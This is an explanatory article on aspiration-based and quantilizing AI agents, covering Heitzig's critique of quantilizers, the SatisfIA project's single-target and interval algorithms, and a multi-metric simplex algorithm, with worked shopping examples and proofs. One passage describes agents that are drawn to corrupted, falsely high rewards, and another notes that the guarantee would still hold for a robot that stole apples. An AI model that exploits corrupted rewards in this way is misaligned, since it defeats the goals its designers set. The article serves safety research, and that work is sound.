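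Quantilizing each step separately makes the guarantee too weak to be useful over many steps. Each action can become up to $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, so a sequence of $T$ actions can become up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely. For ten steps with $q=0.1$, this factor is ten billion. If the expected cost under the base distribution is 0.01, the bound on the agent's expected cost is then 100 million.

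The agent can reach this factor. If the base distribution gives each of ten actions the same probability, the top tenth contains only one action. The agent then takes the highest-ranked action at every step, so it is certain to follow a path that the base distribution takes once in ten billion attempts. To keep the overall factor at 10, the agent would need $q\approx 0.79$ at each step, so it could discard only about the worst fifth of the actions.

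The factor does not grow in this way if the steps are unrelated and their costs add up. Each step's expected cost is then at most $1/q$ times its base cost, so the total expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the total base cost. In most tasks worth planning for, however, the steps are related, because early actions determine which situations the agent meets later.

Sampling whole plans is a partial solution. If the agent draws ten plans from the base distribution and carries out the best, the expected harm is at most ten times that of a single random draw, however many steps the plans have. Carey's quantilizers similarly learned from the best recordings of entire games. The method works as long as reasonably good plans are common. If only one plan in a million accomplishes the task, the agent needs about a million draws, and the bound grows to about a million times the expected harm of a single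 draw.

Another answer uses the structure of a Markov decision process. Suppose the unknown cost is a sum of penalties for the states that the agent passes through. The agent's expected cost then depends only on how often it visits each state. If it visits no state more than ten times as often as the base policy does, its expected cost is at most ten times as high. The agent can find the policy with the highest expected reward under this condition using linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states, so Heitzig's point about computation is much weaker for problems that are small enough for ordinary optimal planning. It still applies to a robot in the real world, where the number of states is astronomical.

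### When harmful options are common

Heitzig also objects that the harmful ways of reaching a goal may not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the case for quantilizers with a large heap of apples of which only one is rotten. A random apple is almost certainly good, but a demanding goal can leave a much smaller heap with the rotten apple still in it. Suppose 1 per cent of the actions in the base distribution are harmful, and only 2 per cent of all actions reach the goal. If every harmful action reaches it, half of the actions that reach it are harmful. The cost theorem still holds, with $q=0.02$ and a bound of 50 times the base rate, but a user would hardly consider a 50 per cent chance of harm safe.

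*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes conditions under which random choice does work. Its agent explores an environment in which some states show a falsely high reward, as when a household robot gets inflated rewards in the shower. After visiting every state, the agent picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there. The threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ of the $n$ states are corrupt. With one corrupt state in 10,000 it is 0.99, and with 100 corrupt states it is 0.9. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent loses little compared with the best policy if only a small fraction of states are corrupt. Heitzig is concerned with environments where the fraction is larger.

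His objection is strongest when the agent draws uniformly from all policies that reach a threshold, because there is no particular reason to expect a random policy for a powerful machine to be safe. Drawing from a base distribution of human behaviour makes harm rarer, but it also restricts the agent to things that people already do. For some goals, neither rule has any safe options. Heitzig thinks that a system should refuse an order for a trillion paperclips, because filling it would probably interfere with what other people want.

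For goals that do have safe solutions, he proposes that the agent look for them directly by comparing acceptable policies on general measures of risk, rather than choosing among them at random. To keep the computation manageable, the agent would do this one action at a time while ensuring that the whole task still meets its target on average.

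## One target: an agent that buys a set number of apples on average

The SatisfIA project builds on Heitzig's idea that an agent can choose one action at a time and still meet its target for the whole task. Heitzig is a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany, where he leads the game theory group that hosts the project. SatisfIA's website lists about 15 volunteers, who work part-time in teams of two or three. AI Safety Camp, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris collaborate with them. One suitable task for a powerful system, according to the website, is to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's economic output.

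### From learning to planning

Heitzig and Clément Dumas began in 2023 with agents that learn by trial and error. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this work, which Dumas did as an intern at PIK in the last year of his bachelor's degree. He changed standard learning algorithms so that the agent would aim for a given average return instead of the highest one.

*Aspiration-based Q-learning*, Dumas's account of the results, explains why learning to hit an average is harder than learning to maximise. A maximiser only needs its estimates to rank the best action first, so it can choose correctly even if every estimate is far too low. An agent that aims for 21 apples on average needs accurate estimates, because if it underestimates how many apples its actions will bring, it chooses actions that bring too many. In Dumas's algorithm, three sets of estimates and the policy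 also depended on one another, which can make learning unstable.

The team decided that these difficulties had more to do with learning than with aspirations, the topic it wanted to study. After discussions with other researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Heitzig switched to planning. A planning agent calculates what to do using a world model that predicts the results of each action. The team assumes that the model is good enough and leaves how to learn it for later.

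Planning also fits another of the team's working hypotheses, that people should write the decision algorithm by hand. A rule that emerges from training might turn out to maximise something, whereas programmers know a handwritten rule in advance and can prove theorems about it. This requirement excludes systems in which a single trained network does everything, as in today's language models.

### One toss of a coin

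The simplest task for such an agent has one metric and one target number, and the expected Total must equal that number. This is stricter than a satisficer's threshold, because a satisficer that needs at least 2.5 apples can still maximise the number it buys, which a target of exactly 2.5 on average rules out.

*Aspiration based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm* uses the shopping trip described at the start, but puts three apples in a pack and ignores money. At the market, the robot can get any average from 3 to 6 apples, depending on how often it buys a second pack. The bus reaches the market two times in three, so taking it allows averages from 2 to 4. Staying at home allows only 0. Over the whole day, the lowest possible average is therefore 0 and the highest is 6.

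The team calls such a range the feasibility interval of a state or an action. The agent finds the upper end by calculating backwards and taking the largest value in each state, as a maximiser does. It finds the lower end the same way, but takes the smallest value.

Any average in the interval is easy to reach. Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples. With probability 5/12 the robot maximises all day, so it walks and buys two packs. Otherwise it minimises all day, so it stays at home. The average is 5/12 · 6 = 2.5. In general, if $\underline V$ and $\overline V$ are the lower and upper ends of the interval, the robot reaches an aspiration $E$ by maximising with probability

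$$p=\frac{E-\underline V}{\overline V-\underline V}.$$

No policy can reach an average outside the interval, because its ends are the lowest and highest averages any policy can achieve. An agent with a correct world model can therefore meet a target of this kind whenever the target is possible. The team calls this the trivial guarantee.

A climate example in the post shows that meeting a target on average can be catastrophic. Suppose people ask an agent to restore the pre-industrial climate and use global mean temperature as the metric. The agent might randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. If it could cool the planet by 6 degrees or heat it by 12, and the target were a cooling of 1.5 degrees, it would cool with probability 3/4 and heat with probability 1/4. The expected temperature would meet the target, but either outcome would be disastrous.

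Tossing a coin at every step makes extreme Totals less likely. In the morning the robot would walk to the market with probability $p'$ and otherwise stay at home. At the market it would buy two packs with the same probability $p'$ and otherwise buy one. The average is then $p'(3+3p')$, which equals 2.5 when $p'$ is about 0.54. The agent can work out the average for any trial value of $p'$ in one backward calculation, and can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The post's objection that it is unclear how to compute $p'$ in practice is therefore weak. Its more serious objection is that the agent would still take an extreme action at every step, and that its behaviour would probably be harder to predict.

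### Algorithm 1

The team's own algorithm lets the agent take moderate actions. The agent always has a state-aspiration, which is the amount it aims to collect on average from now until the end of the task. In each state it goes through four steps.

1. For every action, it sets an action-aspiration, which is the average it would aim for after taking that action. This is the value in the action's feasibility interval that is closest to the state-aspiration.
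2. It picks an under-achieving action, whose action-aspiration is no higher than the state-aspiration, and an over-achieving action, whose action-aspiration is no lower. The same action can fill both roles.
3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their action-aspirations average out to the state-aspiration.
4. It takes the chosen action and observes the next state. The new state-aspiration has the same relative position in that state's feasibility interval as the action-aspiration had in the action's interval.

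Step 2 always has a solution. The first action of the maximising policy can reach at least the state-aspiration, so it can serve as the over-achieving action. Similarly, the first action of the minimising policy can serve as the under-achieving one.

With a state-aspiration of 2.5 apples, the robot sets these action-aspirations in the morning:

| Action | Feasibility interval | Action-aspiration |
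|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent picks staying at home as the under-achieving action and walking to the market as the over-achieving one. It then walks with probability 2.5/3 = 5/6. If it walks, its aspiration at the market is 3, so it buys one pack. The average is 5/6 · 3 = 2.5 apples.

If the robot instead picks the pair of staying at home and taking the bus, it always takes the bus, because the bus alone can meet the aspiration. The aspiration of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new aspiration lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75. It gets this average by buying two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. If the bus is late, the day ends and the aspiration is 0. The overall average is 2/3 · 3.75 = 2.5.

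If the aspiration is 3.5 apples, walking and taking the bus can each meet the target on their own. If the robot picks these two options, it can choose between them with any probability, and the post uses a fair coin. At the market, the robot would aim for 3.5 apples if it had walked and 5.25 if it had taken the bus.

For the aspiration of 2.5, all the methods so far give the same average, but they give very different days:

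| Method | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toss for the whole day | 58% | 0% | 42% | 3.0 |
| A toss between extremes at each step | 46% | 25% | 29% | 2.6 |
| Algorithm 1, walk or stay at home | 17% | 83% | 0% | 1.1 |
| Algorithm 1, bus | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.1 |

The team keeps each action-aspiration as close as possible to the state-aspiration because this tends to keep the spread small. This doesn't always work. For example, the bus matches the aspiration exactly, but because it is unreliable, it gives a larger spread than walking or staying at home.

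A drawback of the rule in step 1 is that it can make the agent behave exactly like a maximiser or a minimiser after taking an action. This happens when the state-aspiration lies outside the action's interval, because the rule then sets the action-aspiration to one end of that interval. For example, a robot that aims for 3 apples after walking is a minimiser at the market. This is harmless when it means buying one pack, but it could be dangerous in a task like the climate example.

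The team suggests two ways to avoid this. The agent could calculate its intervals from two more moderate policies instead of the maximising and minimising ones, though it could then only guarantee targets between the averages of those two policies. Or, in step 1, it could give each action-aspiration the same relative position in its interval as the state-aspiration has in the state's interval.

This second method increases the spread even in simple tasks. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and should buy one in total. Under Algorithm 1, it can toss a coin on the first day and do the opposite on the second, so it always ends up with one apple. Under the second method, it tosses a coin on both days and gets zero, one or two apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

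### Why the agent rescales its target

To average 2.5 apples, the robot has to buy more on the days when the bus is on time to make up for the days when it is late. Subtracting the apples it has already collected from its target would not achieve this. The robot has no apples when it arrives at the market, so its target would stay at 2.5. The nearest possible number is 3, so it would buy one pack, and its average over all days would be 2/3 · 3 = 2 apples.

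Dumas ran into the same problem with his learning agents. In an example from *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, an agent aims for a return of 10, and its first step gives either 15 or 1 with equal probability. After receiving 15 it would need −5, which is impossible, so it ends with 15. After receiving 1 it can still collect the missing 9 and end with 10. Its average return is therefore 12.5. Rescaling avoids this because the new target always lies within the interval of the state that the agent has reached. When each action has only one possible result, rescaling and subtraction give the same target.

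### The proof and its assumptions

The proof that Algorithm 1 meets its target works backwards from the end of the task. In a terminal state the aspiration is 0 and the agent collects nothing more, so the target is met. Now suppose the agent meets its aspiration in every state $s'$ that can follow action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\lambda$ be the relative position of the action-aspiration $E(s,a)$ in the action's interval, which runs from $\underline Q$ to $\overline Q$. If $\delta$ is the Delta expected for the transition to $s'$, the expected Total after taking the action is

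$$\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\Bigl[\delta+\underline V(s')+\lambda\bigl(\overline V(s')-\underline V(s')\bigr)\Bigr]=\underline Q+\lambda\bigl(\overline Q-\underline Q\bigr)=E(s,a).$$

The first equality holds because the Bellman equation makes $\underline Q$ the average of $\delta+\underline V(s')$ over the possible next states, and $\overline Q$ the average of $\delta+\overline V(s')$. So the agent meets its action-aspiration after every action. Step 3 makes the action-aspirations of the two candidates average to the state-aspiration, so the agent also meets its aspiration in state $s$. Repeating this argument backwards, one step at a time, shows that the agent meets its aspiration at the start.

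The proof works however the agent picks its two candidates, as long as one under-achieves and the other over-achieves. The agent can therefore pick them by how safe they look and still meet its target on average. The algorithm is also fast, because it needs only two backward calculations before the task starts and then considers only the actions available in each state. This avoids the problem Heitzig raised with quantilizers that would have to rank every possible policy.

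The argument requires a finite number of states and no way to return to an earlier one. The team expects the idea to extend to tasks with loops or no fixed end, after some extra work to ensure that the averages exist.

The assumption that the world model is correct matters more in practice. If the bus is actually on time only half the time, the robot that takes it gets an average of ½ · 3.75 = 1.875 apples instead of 2.5. The algorithm doesn't correct this, because the robot never compares its results with the model's predictions. Even with a perfect model, the theorem concerns only the chosen metric, so it would also hold for a robot that stole the apples.

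### From a single value to a range

A household rarely needs an average of exactly 2.5 apples. The team also worries that hitting an exact value requires a very precise policy, and that such policies may be dangerous. Algorithm 2 therefore accepts an interval as the aspiration.

It gives each action an aspiration interval that lies inside the action's feasibility interval, is no wider than the state's aspiration interval, and is as close to the state's interval as possible. It compares midpoints to pick the under-achieving and over-achieving actions, then sets their probabilities so that their midpoints average to the midpoint of the state's interval. After the action, it rescales each end of the interval as Algorithm 1 rescales a single value.

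Suppose the robot should bring home between 2 and 3 apples on average, and the closest suitable interval for walking is 3 to 4. The midpoints of these intervals are 2.5 and 3.5. If the other candidate is staying at home, which brings no apples, the robot walks with probability 2.5/3.5 = 5/7. Multiplying 3 and 4 by 5/7 gives about 2.1 and 2.9, so the overall average stays within the target range as long as the robot averages between 3 and 4 apples on the days it walks.

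The team proves that the expected Total always lies in the original interval. It always equals the interval's midpoint, so the agent doesn't use the leeway the user has given it. The probabilities preserve the midpoint in each state, and rescaling preserves it between states, so the proof for Algorithm 1 also applies to the midpoint. In the example, the robot aims for 3.5 apples at the market, and its overall average is 5/7 · 3.5 = 2.5.

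The agent could use the leeway by choosing its probabilities more freely. In the example, the average is certain to stay between 2 and 3 if the agent walks with a probability between 2/3 and 3/4. The later algorithm of Dima and colleagues, which also handles several metrics, does something similar. With one metric, the agent picks whichever action it prefers, adds a counteracting action if necessary, and then makes the preferred action as likely as the aspiration allows.

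An interval can also express a satisficer's goal. "At least 2 apples" means an average between 2 and 6, since 6 is the maximum. Dima and colleagues point out that their agent can start with such a goal and still become more moderate than a satisficer. If the robot takes the bus, it can average at most 4 apples, so its aspiration shrinks to between 2 and 4. At the market, their algorithm keeps the width of this range but centres it in the market's interval, giving 3.5 to 5.5. The robot can then no longer buy two packs every time, as a satisficer could.

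### What the average leaves open

The guarantee limits single trips only indirectly. If a Total can't be negative, an average of 2.5 apples means the robot brings home 25 or more on at most one trip in ten. For a metric that can be positive or negative, such as a change in temperature, the average gives no such limit, because an extreme rise can cancel out an extreme fall.

For the weekly errand with packs of fifteen, the family can correct errors from week to week because each target depends on how many apples are left. Suppose the robot averages 21 apples by sometimes buying one pack and sometimes two. In a week with one pack, a family that started with 5 apples has 20 and is one short. In a week with two packs, it has 14 left over and asks for only 12 the next time. But if the robot averages 21 by sometimes staying at home, the family has only 5 apples for that week, and the higher target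 the following week comes too late to help.

The team plans to allow stricter tasks that also limit the spread of outcomes. In the apple example, the household could ask for an average stock of 26 apples after the trip, with a standard deviation of at most 3 and no more than a 5 per cent chance of having fewer than 10. Another condition the team suggests is a 95 per cent chance that at least 8 billion humans survive.

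*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) assumes a utility function $u$ that turns an agent's returns $R$ on all objectives into one number. A designer can then maximise either $u(\mathbb E[R])$, the utility of the average outcome, or $\mathbb E[u(R)]$, the average utility of the outcomes. The two are equal if $u$ is a weighted sum, but otherwise maximising them can lead to different policies.

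The utility of the average outcome suits a mining company that supplies several resources and cares about the average amount of each, but not a patient, who goes through a course of treatment only once. It can be unsuitable even for repeated tasks. A commute that is fast and comfortable on some days and miserable on others can be acceptable on average and still make the commuter unhappy.

Roijers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cook who has limited time to catch fish and gather wood for a feast. Grilling each fish takes two pieces of wood. A time step spent fishing yields a fish with probability 0.1, and one spent gathering yields a piece of wood with probability 0.9. If the cook tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to spend all 40 steps on fish or on wood, the average is 2 fish and more than 17 pieces of wood. That average outcome has a utility of 2, because there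 is enough wood to grill both fish. But the average utility is 0, because the cook always ends up with only fish or only wood and can never serve grilled fish.

To get a good result every time, the cook has to keep track of what is already in the basket. With five steps left, it is better to look for wood if the cook has caught two fish, but to keep fishing for another step or two if the cook has caught none. An agent that only looks ahead can't make this distinction. In experiments by Roijers and colleagues, agents that could see how much they had already gathered did much better at this task than agents that couldn't.

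*Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to fairness between objectives. In its example, power plants supply several districts of a city and must serve every district each day, since residents won't accept a supply that is fair only on average. The paper measures fairness by multiplying the returns on all objectives, so a zero for any district makes the score zero.

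In one example, two agents can either deliver 5 units to each of two objectives every time, or toss a coin and deliver 11 units to one objective and none to the other. The coin toss gives each objective an average of 5.5 units. A method that multiplies the two averages prefers the coin toss, because 5.5 · 5.5 = 30.25 is more than 5 · 5 = 25. If the method instead scores each run, the coin toss always gets 0 and the equal division wins. An agent with an aspiration of 5 to 6 units on average for each objective would accept either plan, because both plans' averages lie in that range.

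Chouaki and colleagues then train groups of agents to maximise the average score per run. In one task, three agents make up to nine deliveries to three types of household. Making three deliveries to each type scores 27, and the next best split, of four, three and two, scores 24. The trained agents average about 25, and the researchers conclude that they must have learned to divide the deliveries equally. But this average doesn't show that every run was equal, because the agents would also average 25 if a third of the runs scored 27 and the rest scored 24. The share of equal runs is probably higher than a third, since later deliveries count for less in the reported average. The method also needs a lot of training, and the researchers say it can handle only a limited number of agents and objectives.

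As with overspending, the household can control single trips by adding a metric that equals 1 on a good day, when the robot brings home 2 to 4 apples, and 0 otherwise. The state then has to include the number of apples bought so far, which makes the world model larger.

The new metric can conflict with the old one. If apples come in packs of three, a robot that averages exactly 2.5 apples can have a good day on at most five days in six. If the household accepts any average from 2 to 3, the robot can walk, buy one pack and bring home 3 apples every day. Algorithm 2 would never settle on this plan, because it aims for an average of 2.5 and can't account for a second metric.

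## Several targets at once: the simplex algorithm

Dima and colleagues extend the method from one metric to any number of them. Their agent still chooses one action at a time and still passes an aspiration from step to step, but the shape of what it can achieve changes. With one metric, the achievable averages form an interval, which two numbers describe completely. With two metrics they form a polygon, and it can have far too many corners to list. The agent therefore confines itself to a triangle inside the polygon, or to the triangle's counterpart in higher dimensions, which mathematicians call a simplex. (The simplex method for solving linear programs is something else.)

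### Writing a task as a set

The user states the aspiration as a convex polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and no dents. The order for ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each involves three metrics. If $o$, $a$ and $c$ are the expected numbers of oranges, apples and euros, the aspiration is

$$\{(o,a,c):\; o\ge 0,\; a\ge 0,\; o+a=10,\; 0\le c\le 10\}.$$

This is a rectangle in three-dimensional space. At each corner, the robot brings home either ten oranges or ten apples and pays either nothing or ten euros.

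The climate task on SatisfIA's website asks for between zero and two degrees of warming with no loss of economic output. These conditions describe an unbounded strip, because they set no upper limit on output. A polytope has to be bounded, so the user would add a limit at some level of output that can't be reached anyway.

Limits on the probability of events can be written in the same form. Each event gets a metric that is 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, like the earlier one for overspending. If a delivery robot should arrive on time with probability at least 0.9 and damage something with probability at most 0.01, the aspiration is a thin rectangle. With $k$ desirable events, each with probability at least $\alpha$, and $d-k$ undesirable ones, each with probability at most $\beta$, the aspiration is $[\alpha,1]^k\times[0,\beta]^{d-k}$. The events may overlap or influence each other.

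Computer scientists who check the reliability of software and machines have long worked on tasks of this kind. The smallest example in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) has a controller with three actions. The first reaches one goal with probability 0.6, the second reaches another goal with probability 0.8, and the third reaches each goal with probability 0.5. Tossing a coin to choose between the first and third actions gives probabilities of 0.55 for the first goal and 0.25 for the second. No mixture of the three gives 0.6 for both goals, so an aspiration of 0.6 for each is infeasible.

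### What the agent could achieve

The feasibility set $\mathcal V(s)$ contains every expected Total that some policy can still achieve from state $s$ onwards, and $\mathcal Q(s,a)$ contains those that remain possible after action $a$. In a terminal state the set contains only zero. All the others follow by working backwards, much as with the Bellman equation:

$$\mathcal Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[\delta(s,a,s')+\mathcal V(s')\bigr],\qquad \mathcal V(s)=\bigcup_{p}\,\sum_a p(a)\,\mathcal Q(s,a).$$

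$\delta(s,a,s')$ is the list of Deltas for the transition. The average of two sets is the set of all averages of a point from one and a point from the other. The environment fixes the weights in the first equation, but the agent chooses them in the second, so the union there is over every probability distribution $p$ over the actions. The result is the convex hull of the union of all the actions' sets.

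Suppose a household wants oranges and apples. Its robot can go to a corner shop, which sells each customer up to eight pieces of fruit in any mix. Or it can go to a wholesaler, where each customer must take a crate of five oranges and five apples and may add up to six more pieces. With oranges on the horizontal axis, the corner shop's set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (8, 0) and (0, 8). The wholesaler's is the triangle with corners (5, 5), (11, 5) and (5, 11). The hull of the two triangles is a pentagon, because one of their six corners, (5, 5), lies inside it.

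A single choice has turned two triangles into a pentagon. If an earlier action led by chance to one of two such pentagons, and their sides pointed in different directions, their average would have ten sides. Etessami and colleagues prove that the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, even with only two event probabilities. They construct models with $n$ states whose trade-off curve, the part of the boundary where one probability can rise only if the other falls, has at least $n^{c\log n}$ corners for some constant $c>0$. An agent that tracked feasibility sets exactly would have to list at least that many corners for a single state.

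### Three policies in place of a polygon

Dima and colleagues replace each feasibility set with a simplex. Before the task starts, the agent fixes $d+1$ reference policies, where $d$ is the number of metrics. For each policy, it calculates the expected Total from every state and after every action, using the ordinary Bellman equation. The reference simplex $\mathcal V^{\mathcal R}(s)$ is the convex hull of the $d+1$ values at state $s$, and $\mathcal Q^{\mathcal R}(s,a)$ is the convex hull of the $d+1$ values after action $a$ in that state. For two metrics, the agent stores three points for each state and three for each action in that state, however complicated the true sets are.

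In the fruit example, the first reference policy could go to the corner shop and buy nothing. The second could go to the wholesaler and add six oranges to the crate, and the third could go there and add six apples. Each policy also needs a choice for the shop it doesn't visit. The first could take only the crate at the wholesaler, while at the corner shop the second could buy eight oranges and the third eight apples. Each action's reference triangle is then exactly its feasibility set. The morning's triangle has corners at (0, 0), (11, 5) and (5, 11), and covers a little over half of the pentagon's area. The robot could buy eight oranges and no apples, but it can't aim for that with these reference policies.

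The loss matters only if it excludes the user's aspiration. The feasibility set is the convex hull of the pure policies' Totals, so every feasible point lies in some simplex whose corners are Totals of pure policies. A suitable set of $d+1$ reference policies therefore exists for any aspiration that some policy can meet.

Each corner of the state's simplex is the value of some reference policy, so it also belongs to the simplex of the action that policy takes first. Since any point in the state's simplex is a weighted average of the corners, the agent can always reach it by mixing these actions.

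### Choosing an action

In each state the agent holds a state-aspiration $\mathcal E$ that lies inside the state's reference simplex. It then goes through five steps.

1. It draws a straight line from the centre of $\mathcal E$ to each corner of the state's simplex. For each line, it collects the actions whose own simplices touch the line. These are the directional action sets.
2. It picks one free candidate from all available actions and one directional candidate from each directional set, $d+2$ candidates in total.
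3. It gives each candidate an action-aspiration by moving a copy of $\mathcal E$ into the candidate's simplex, and shrinking the copy if it doesn't fit.
4. It calculates probabilities for the candidates such that the average of their action-aspirations lies inside $\mathcal E$ and the free candidate is as likely as possible.
5. It draws a candidate with these probabilities, takes the action and remembers its action-aspiration.

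No directional set is empty, because the reference policy at the corner begins with an action whose simplex contains that corner. The agent may pick the free candidate by any rule, including one that considers safety.

Suppose the household wants between 3 and 5 oranges and between 3 and 5 apples on average. The aspiration is a square centred at (4, 4). Buying four of each from the corner shop would meet it, but suppose the agent has some reason to prefer the wholesaler and makes it the free candidate. The corner shop is then the only possible directional candidate on the line from (4, 4) to (0, 0), since the wholesaler's triangle begins at (5, 5).

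For the free candidate, the agent moves the square towards the centre of the wholesaler's triangle until the whole square is inside. The square then covers 5 to 7 oranges and 5 to 7 apples. For the corner shop, the agent moves the square towards (0, 0) until its upper right corner is within the limit of eight pieces. The square then covers 2 to 4 of each fruit, and the agent does not have to shrink it in either case.

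The agent now solves a linear program:

$$\text{maximise } p_0\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i=0}^{d+1}p_i\,\mathcal E_{a_i}\subseteq\mathcal E,$$

where the $p_i$ are probabilities that add up to 1. The candidates for the other two directions can't make the wholesaler any likelier here, so they drop out. Going to the wholesaler with probability 1/3 and to the corner shop with probability 2/3 gives an average from ⅓ · 5 + ⅔ · 2 = 3 to ⅓ · 7 + ⅔ · 4 = 5 of each fruit. This is exactly the household's range, and any higher probability for the wholesaler would push the upper end above 5.

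The agent can take its preferred action more often if it gives up some leeway for later. Dima and colleagues allow a shrinking schedule, which caps the size of the copies in step 3. Smaller squares also need shorter shifts, and the effect is large in the example.

| Size of the copies | Wholesaler, each fruit | Corner shop, each fruit | Probability of the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 to 7 | 2 to 4 | 1/3 |
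| Half as wide | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 | 1/2 |
| A single point | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In the last row the robot always goes to the wholesaler and takes only the crate, which is acceptable but leaves it no choice once it gets there. The paper suggests a schedule that spreads the freedom of choice over the whole task. With $T$ steps to go, the agent multiplies the width of the copies by at most $(1-1/T)^{1/d}$, which multiplies their area or volume by at most $1-1/T$. At this limit, the area falls over ten steps to nine tenths of the original, then eight tenths, and so on to zero.

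Without such a schedule, the free candidate can end up with zero probability. If the corner shop sold up to twelve pieces, its triangle would contain the whole square. The square would then stay where it is, with nothing to offset the wholesaler's surplus, so even rare visits to the wholesaler would raise the upper end of the average above 5. Halving the width restores a probability of 1/3.

### Why the probabilities always exist

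The linear program needs at least one solution, or the agent would be stuck. The proof ignores the free candidate and shows that the directional ones are enough. The centre of $\mathcal E$ lies inside the state's simplex, so it is a weighted average of the corners. In the example the weights are 1/2 for (0, 0) and 1/4 for each of the other two. With these weights, the arrows from the centre to the corners cancel out:

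$$\tfrac12(-4,-4)+\tfrac14(7,1)+\tfrac14(1,7)=(0,0).$$

Each directional candidate's copy of $\mathcal E$ has moved along one of these arrows, though usually not all the way. If a copy moved only a short distance, the agent gives its candidate a larger probability so that the shifts still cancel. The average of the copies then has the same centre as $\mathcal E$, and it fits inside $\mathcal E$ because every copy has the same shape as $\mathcal E$ and is no larger. If one of the copies did not have to move, the agent can take that candidate with certainty.

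### After the next state is known

After the agent acts, chance determines the next state, and the agent needs a new state-aspiration suited to that state. With one metric, it kept the same relative position in the new interval. The equivalent for a simplex is to keep the same weights on the corners.

Suppose a different robot walks to a market with two stalls and has time for only one. The metrics are apples and euros. Each stall sells a customer up to six apples on a normal day and up to two on a busy day, and both kinds of day are equally likely. One stall charges a euro per apple and the other 50 cents. The first reference policy buys nothing, the second buys as many apples as possible at the expensive stall, and the third buys as many as possible at the cheap one. The walk has a Delta of zero.

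| | Buy nothing | Expensive stall | Cheap stall | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | (0, 0) | (6, 6) | (6, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Busy day | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | (4/3, 1) |
| Before the robot knows which | (0, 0) | (4, 4) | (4, 2) | (8/3, 2) |

The last row is the reference triangle of the action "walk to the market", and each of its entries is the average of the two above it. If the agent aims for the centre of this triangle, 8/3 apples for 2 euros, it gives each corner a weight of 1/3. The same weights give 4 apples for 3 euros on a normal day and 4/3 of an apple for 1 euro on a busy day. The average of these two results is again 8/3 apples for 2 euros.

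The paper calls the rule that takes a point in the action's simplex to the matching point in the next state's simplex a tracing map. It preserves the average for any weights $\lambda_i$, because every reference policy's value obeys the Bellman equation:

$$\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\Bigl[\delta(s,a,s')+\sum_i\lambda_iV^{\pi_i}(s')\Bigr]=\sum_i\lambda_iQ^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

The map requires that no simplex is flat. A triangle, for example, is flat when all three corners lie on one line. Dima and colleagues expect the requirement to hold almost always if there are enough actions with enough different consequences. It fails in the earlier example of the small shopping trip, where every apple at the market costs exactly one euro. If the aspiration is a single point, the agent could avoid the problem by passing on the weights instead of the point.

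Applying the tracing map to every point of the action-aspiration would often produce too large a set. Suppose reference policy B brings four more apples than policy A in one possible next state, but two fewer in the other. If both states are equally likely, B brings one more on average. If the action-aspiration allows an average of 0.2 to 0.4 apples more than A brings, the map turns this into 0.8 to 1.6 more in the first state and 0.4 to 0.8 fewer in the second. An agent that aimed for the lowest permitted number in both states would average the same as A, and one that aimed for the highest would average 0.6 more, so both would miss the original range. This can't happen with one metric, because the two reference policies are then the minimiser and the maximiser, and the maximiser never scores below the minimiser in any state.

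The agent therefore maps only the centre of the action-aspiration. It places a copy of the set around the new centre and shrinks it just enough to fit inside the next state's simplex. At the market, suppose the action-aspiration is a square centred at (8/3, 2) with sides of 2/3, the largest that fits there. On a normal day the square fits around (4, 3) without shrinking, so the robot aims for 3.67 to 4.33 apples and 2.67 to 3.33 euros. On a busy day the triangle is small, so the square's sides shrink to 1/3 and the robot aims for 1.17 to 1.5 apples and 0.83 to 1.17 euros. The averages over both days stay inside the original square.

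### The guarantee

At every step, the average of the action-aspirations lies in the state-aspiration, and the average of the next state-aspirations, each with its Delta added, lies in the action-aspiration. The backward proof for one metric therefore also applies to several. If the world model is correct and the user's aspiration overlaps the reference simplex of the starting state, the expected Total lies in the aspiration. If the overlap is only partial, the agent uses a part of the aspiration that lies inside the simplex.

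Moving a copy instead of stretching it also made the satisficer that took the bus more moderate. In a task with one metric, a satisficer turns into an ordinary aspiration agent whenever the next state offers a wider range than the action did, because the copy no longer reaches the top of the range. Dima and colleagues note that stretching the interval with the tracing map would restore behaviour like a quantilizer's, where every feasible average above the threshold stays possible. The example with policies A and B shows that this option does not work with several metrics.

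### Searching for reference policies

The guarantee depends on reference policies whose simplex overlaps the aspiration, so the agent must first find them. It picks a feasible point $x$ inside the aspiration and a random direction. Working backwards from the end of the task, it then builds a pure policy that always chooses the action whose expected Total, as seen from $x$, is closest in angle to that direction. For each further policy, it searches on the other side of $x$, using the average of the directions from the earlier policies' Totals to $x$. Once it has at least $d+1$ policies, it uses linear programming to check whether their Totals surround $x$. If they do, the linear program also gives $d+1$ of them that are sufficient.

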